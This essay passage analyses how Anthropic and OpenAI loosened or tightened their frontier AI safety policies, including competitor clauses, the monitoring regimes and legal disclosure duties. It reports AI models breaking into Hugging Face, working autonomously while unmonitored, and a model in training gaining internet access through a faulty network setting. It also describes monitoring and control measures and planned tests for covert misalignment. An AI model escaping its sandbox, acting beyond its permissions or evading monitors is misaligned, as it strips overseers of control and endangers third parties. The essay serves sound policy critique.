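The list of changes includes several small relaxations of the rules and the reasons for them. Anthropic's first policy required tests at least every three months. In 2024 the company completed one round three days late, and the next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said that the delay had allowed better tests and that the longer interval would prevent rushed ones. This is plausible, since a hurried test can miss what a model is able to do, but the company was also relaxing a deadline it had missed.

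The same review found that some tests had not been designed to show the safety margin mentioned in the policy. That margin was meant to allow a sixfold increase in scale before a model reached the next threshold. The company said nobody could yet predict such a margin with confidence, and the new policy replaced it with an informal estimate.

Another loosening came in May 2025, when Anthropic first activated a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. A revision on 14 May dropped the requirement that the security safeguards protect against sophisticated insiders. Until then, the policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a state. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past the model's safeguards, and that the few employees who could steal a model added little to it. The argument may be right, but the revision made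 the new standard easier to meet just as it became binding.

Later changes concern a threshold that determines when outsiders must get involved. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. This happens if the models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

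Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026. The July revision addresses a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research while other sources of progress decline. Suppose models used to improve ninefold a year by some measure. Without AI tools they would now improve only threefold, but with the tools they still improve ninefold. The tools have doubled the pace, since two years of threefold improvement multiply to nine. Under the July version this doesn't cross the threshold, because overall progress is no faster than before. Doubling the old pace would mean an 81-fold improvement in a year.

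Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration, and a constant pace is not acceleration. That definition is defensible, but it means that a company whose models produced half of its research progress might not have to seek an outside review of its risk report.

Although some revisions loosened requirements, one in April 2026 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review at any time and to approve or refuse the company's choice of reviewers.

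### Dropping the commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes, this included a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time. The largest change in Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was to drop that promise as a general rule.

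Anthropic gave three reasons. The first was that its ambiguous thresholds made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The second was that governments had moved slowly and the political mood in the United States had turned against regulation. The third was that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards that the most capable models would need. According to a report by the research organisation RAND, the highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

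The new policy adds the argument that if one careful company pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. The company was therefore responding to what it expected its rivals to do, rather than to a loss or an accident.

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For highly capable models, two situations still commit it to delaying if necessary:

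- Anthropic has a clear lead, in which case it must be able to argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk;
- every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, in which case Anthropic must match their overall level of protection.

The most important case lies between these and is a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. The old promise already had an exception for much the same case. From October 2024, a footnote said that Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. The new policy puts that freedom in its main text and says only that the company would strongly consider a pause.

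The obvious objection is that every developer can use the same reasoning. Suppose three companies each have a model that could help a terrorist, who needs only one, and the yearly chance of an attack is 3%. If one company withdraws its model, the terrorist uses another, and the chance is still 3%. Each company can truthfully say that it adds nothing to the risk, yet the risk would disappear if all three held back. Anthropic recognises this problem and tries to solve it by promising to match careful competitors. But the promise applies only if all the relevant competitors are careful, so one careless competitor releases Anthropic from it.

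A promise to pause was also meant to bind the company when pausing became expensive. If the company can withdraw the promise once it expects that expense, the promise provides little protection in the case it was written for. The earlier self in the model of commitment and flexibility faces the same difficulty, except that here nobody outside the company enforces the commitment.

A defender of the change could argue that the old promise might have failed anyway, but less visibly. Anthropic writes that it could have kept the promise in name only by defining its future safeguards so they were easy to meet. In 2012, JPMorgan's limit stayed at $95 million while a new model halved the measured risk, and hardly anyone outside the bank noticed. In Anthropic's case, everyone can see that the promise is gone. Anthropic also made the change before its models reached the relevant levels, when there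 was time to debate it.

Under the new policy, if the argument from competition plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the company's risk report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide and then inform them. This is a real check, although an internal one. On balance, the company loosened its policy in an unusually open way, but the openness didn't strengthen the remaining commitment.

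### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's policy has an exception much like Anthropic's old footnote. Its 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as overall risk doesn't rise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. When OpenAI published the framework, it said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge any adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

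The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. In the example of the three companies, each can drop its safeguards once another has done so, and overall risk doesn't rise at any step after the first. The requirement to remain more protective than the rival is a stronger limit, because it stops OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the rival's level. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met either condition.

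The clause apparently still stands. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but it does not seem to have published a replacement for the 2025 version by the end of November. There is also no sign that OpenAI has ever used the clause.

### After the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI said it had been testing the models' hacking skills on a benchmark and had made them less likely than usual to refuse such tasks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

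Weeks later, on 7 August, OpenAI separately concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the higher of the framework's two levels. It was responding to new evidence about the model's ability, not to an accident involving Astra.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, names both developments as reasons for a series of stricter controls. The company:

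- paused for two weeks one type of training on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold;
- required stronger isolation for software that runs code written by a model;
- extended its monitoring to all such training, and all evaluations, in which its more capable models use tools;
- from 7 August, also monitored every other use of Astra with tools.

If the monitoring system flags a likely violation of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and they are expected to pause the work if they can't. The default is therefore to stop, whereas traders at Citigroup could click past soft limits and carry on. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, which is probably more than a company would use if it only wanted to look careful.

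The controls did not prevent another breach on 20 September, when a model in training used a faulty network setting to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's safety post of 18 November.

The changes at the two companies had different triggers, and the trigger tells us something about the direction.

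| Trigger | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Expected competition | Anthropic drops its general promise to pause | Looser |
| Difficulty of testing | Anthropic extends its test interval from three months to six | Looser |
| New evidence about a model | OpenAI monitors every use of Astra with tools | Tighter |
| An incident | OpenAI isolates and monitors more of its research | Tighter |

These few cases come from only two companies, so they can't establish a rule. In them, the pressure to loosen thresholds came from rivals and from the difficulty of measurement, not from a need to recover from a loss, as it might for a trader. Harm and evidence of danger led to stricter controls. A safeguard that restricts a developer's discretion only after an accident would not have applied to either loosening in the table.

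### A requirement left blank and a disputed one

OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but the framework doesn't contain that standard. A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

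In August 2026, when Astra already existed, OpenAI found that it could not rule out that the model met the Critical threshold. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the strictest new security rules, while much of the rest was delayed. On 1 September, 25 days after that finding, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold and set out safeguards for releasing it.

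The halt may not have applied during those days, because OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was at the Critical level. The larger weakness is that OpenAI itself ends the halt by writing the missing standard. The threshold had been fixed since April 2025, but what the company had to do on reaching it was left open, so OpenAI could decide how much the threshold restrained it.

There were good reasons not to set the standard earlier. In 2025 OpenAI could hardly have known which controls a model like Astra would need, and it learned things about isolation and monitoring from the July incident that an earlier standard would probably have missed. But the framework could still have set minimum requirements, for example that the board's committee approve the new standard and that OpenAI publish it some weeks before resuming work.

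A requirement can also be loose because its wording is ambiguous. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach the High level for cyberattacks. Safety experts said OpenAI had failed to apply the safeguards the framework required against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and said this model had not shown that ability. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) recounts the dispute.

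The framework's text gives some support to both readings. In its table, the column describing the danger includes the words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The column on safeguards requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use, without that condition. The experts' reading is closer to the requirement itself, while OpenAI's relies on the reason for it.

The difference became important in July. The models that broke into Hugging Face reportedly worked on their own for days, which Fortune notes would seem to meet OpenAI's condition. OpenAI may not have known beforehand that they could. If so, the safeguard would take effect only after the models had worked this way, because it depended on a demonstrated ability.

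### What the law adds

Governments have begun to make these voluntary policies legally required. California, New York and the EU now have rules requiring developers of the most capable models to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and to review them at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. A developer that signs it must record how and why it changed its framework and give the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days.

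Under these rules, a developer can change its framework more easily than it can ignore it. If the framework forbids releasing a model without a certain safeguard, releasing it anyway would break California's law. But the developer could remove the requirement on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and publish its justification on 31 March. It would have to publish a report on the model at release, so the public would learn something before 31 March. But nobody would have had a chance to object to the change, and the law doesn't require an outside auditor to agree with the reasons for it.

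The duties may also apply to a different document from the one the public discusses. Anthropic deals with the legal requirements in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May that explains how its practices meet the laws in California and the EU. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. If a company removes one of those extra practices, it may be able to leave its legal document unchanged, in which case the duty to explain the change might not apply.

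California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the courts may soon test how far a state can go. The state's attorney general counted the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can make a company more careful next time, but it doesn't give anyone the power to approve a threshold in advance.

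### Letting outsiders in

Outsiders can learn a company's rules from public notice, but someone has to see the underlying evidence to check whether the company follows those rules and whether its risk estimates are sound.

Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewers don't assess whether the resulting decisions were safe. A fuller review covers the risk reports that the company publishes every three to six months. Reviewers of these reports see almost everything, publish their disagreements and say whether the company was right to keep parts of the report from the public. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there.

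This fuller review is compulsory only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge the report's conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable. The Trust can ask for a review in other cases, which partly makes up for these limits.

The timing limits what an outside review can achieve. Reviewers get the report within a week after the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. The comments could arrive 37 days after the directors received the report, by which time the company may have released the model. Anthropic says it is working towards finishing the outside review before the directors' review and may later require this, which would allow the directors to consider the reviewers' comments before making a decision.

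OpenAI began embedded outside assessments in November 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will work with the company's internal models and systems. Apollo Research will examine whether selected models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest training run of the kind it paused in August. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish its findings.

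These assessors can see model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro. This access addresses a weakness of independent approval in trading, where an approver who sees only what the trader shows her can't add much. But nothing in the description indicates that the assessors can stop a training run or refuse a higher threshold. OpenAI also chose the assessors, though it has set rules on conflicts of interest and on settling disputes.

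### Does notice restrain a company that keeps the power to decide?

Public notice works only through people who can impose consequences on a developer for a bad change, such as customers, employees, journalists, legislators and prosecutors. It has had some modest effects so far. After version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy appeared, readers pointed out two unclear passages, and the company rewrote them. Outside experts could accuse OpenAI of neglecting a safeguard only because the requirement was public. Neither company reversed a decision in these cases. OpenAI kept to its reading of the framework, and Anthropic has not restored its general promise to pause.

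Employees may be a more effective audience than the public because they know more than outsiders and the company needs their work. Anthropic must share its complete risk reports with at least 200 employees. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and the board receives a quarterly summary. But employees depend on the company for their income, and their access to the complete reports has narrowed. Before July 2026, all staff with ordinary clearance were entitled to them. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of the information when it made the change.

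Public notice would restrain developers more if it came earlier. A developer could publish any proposed loosening 30 days before it took effect, with its reasons and an outside reviewer's opinion, and make any tightening effective at once. The delay would have inconvenienced Anthropic very little in February 2026, since it was preparing for a situation that had not arisen. A delay would do more harm if a badly drafted rule were holding up useful work. A company in a close race would also be tempted to call every change a clarification, so somebody outside the company would have to decide which changes count as loosening.

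There is still a case for flexible thresholds, because the science is young and several early rules were mistaken or impossible to apply. Anthropic's first policy called for stricter safeguards once models reached a certain level of ability to copy themselves and survive on their own. A year later, the company concluded that this level didn't justify them. It also found that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. A company stuck with its 2023 rules would have spent effort on the wrong dangers, and OpenAI would have had no rule that fitted what happened in July 2026. But the case for flexibility is much stronger for replacing a test with a better one than for changing the level of danger that a company accepts.

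On 30 November 2026, OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows and as people's own abilities improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each new threshold, starting with evidence that they can monitor their systems' behaviour well enough. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but acknowledges that such scores don't show whether anyone can control the model.

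Shared limits would remove the excuse that a less careful rival would go ahead anyway. But confidence in safety can't be measured directly, and the companies that want higher limits would supply most of the evidence for it. If they also judged that evidence, they could raise the limits whenever enough of them wanted to proceed.
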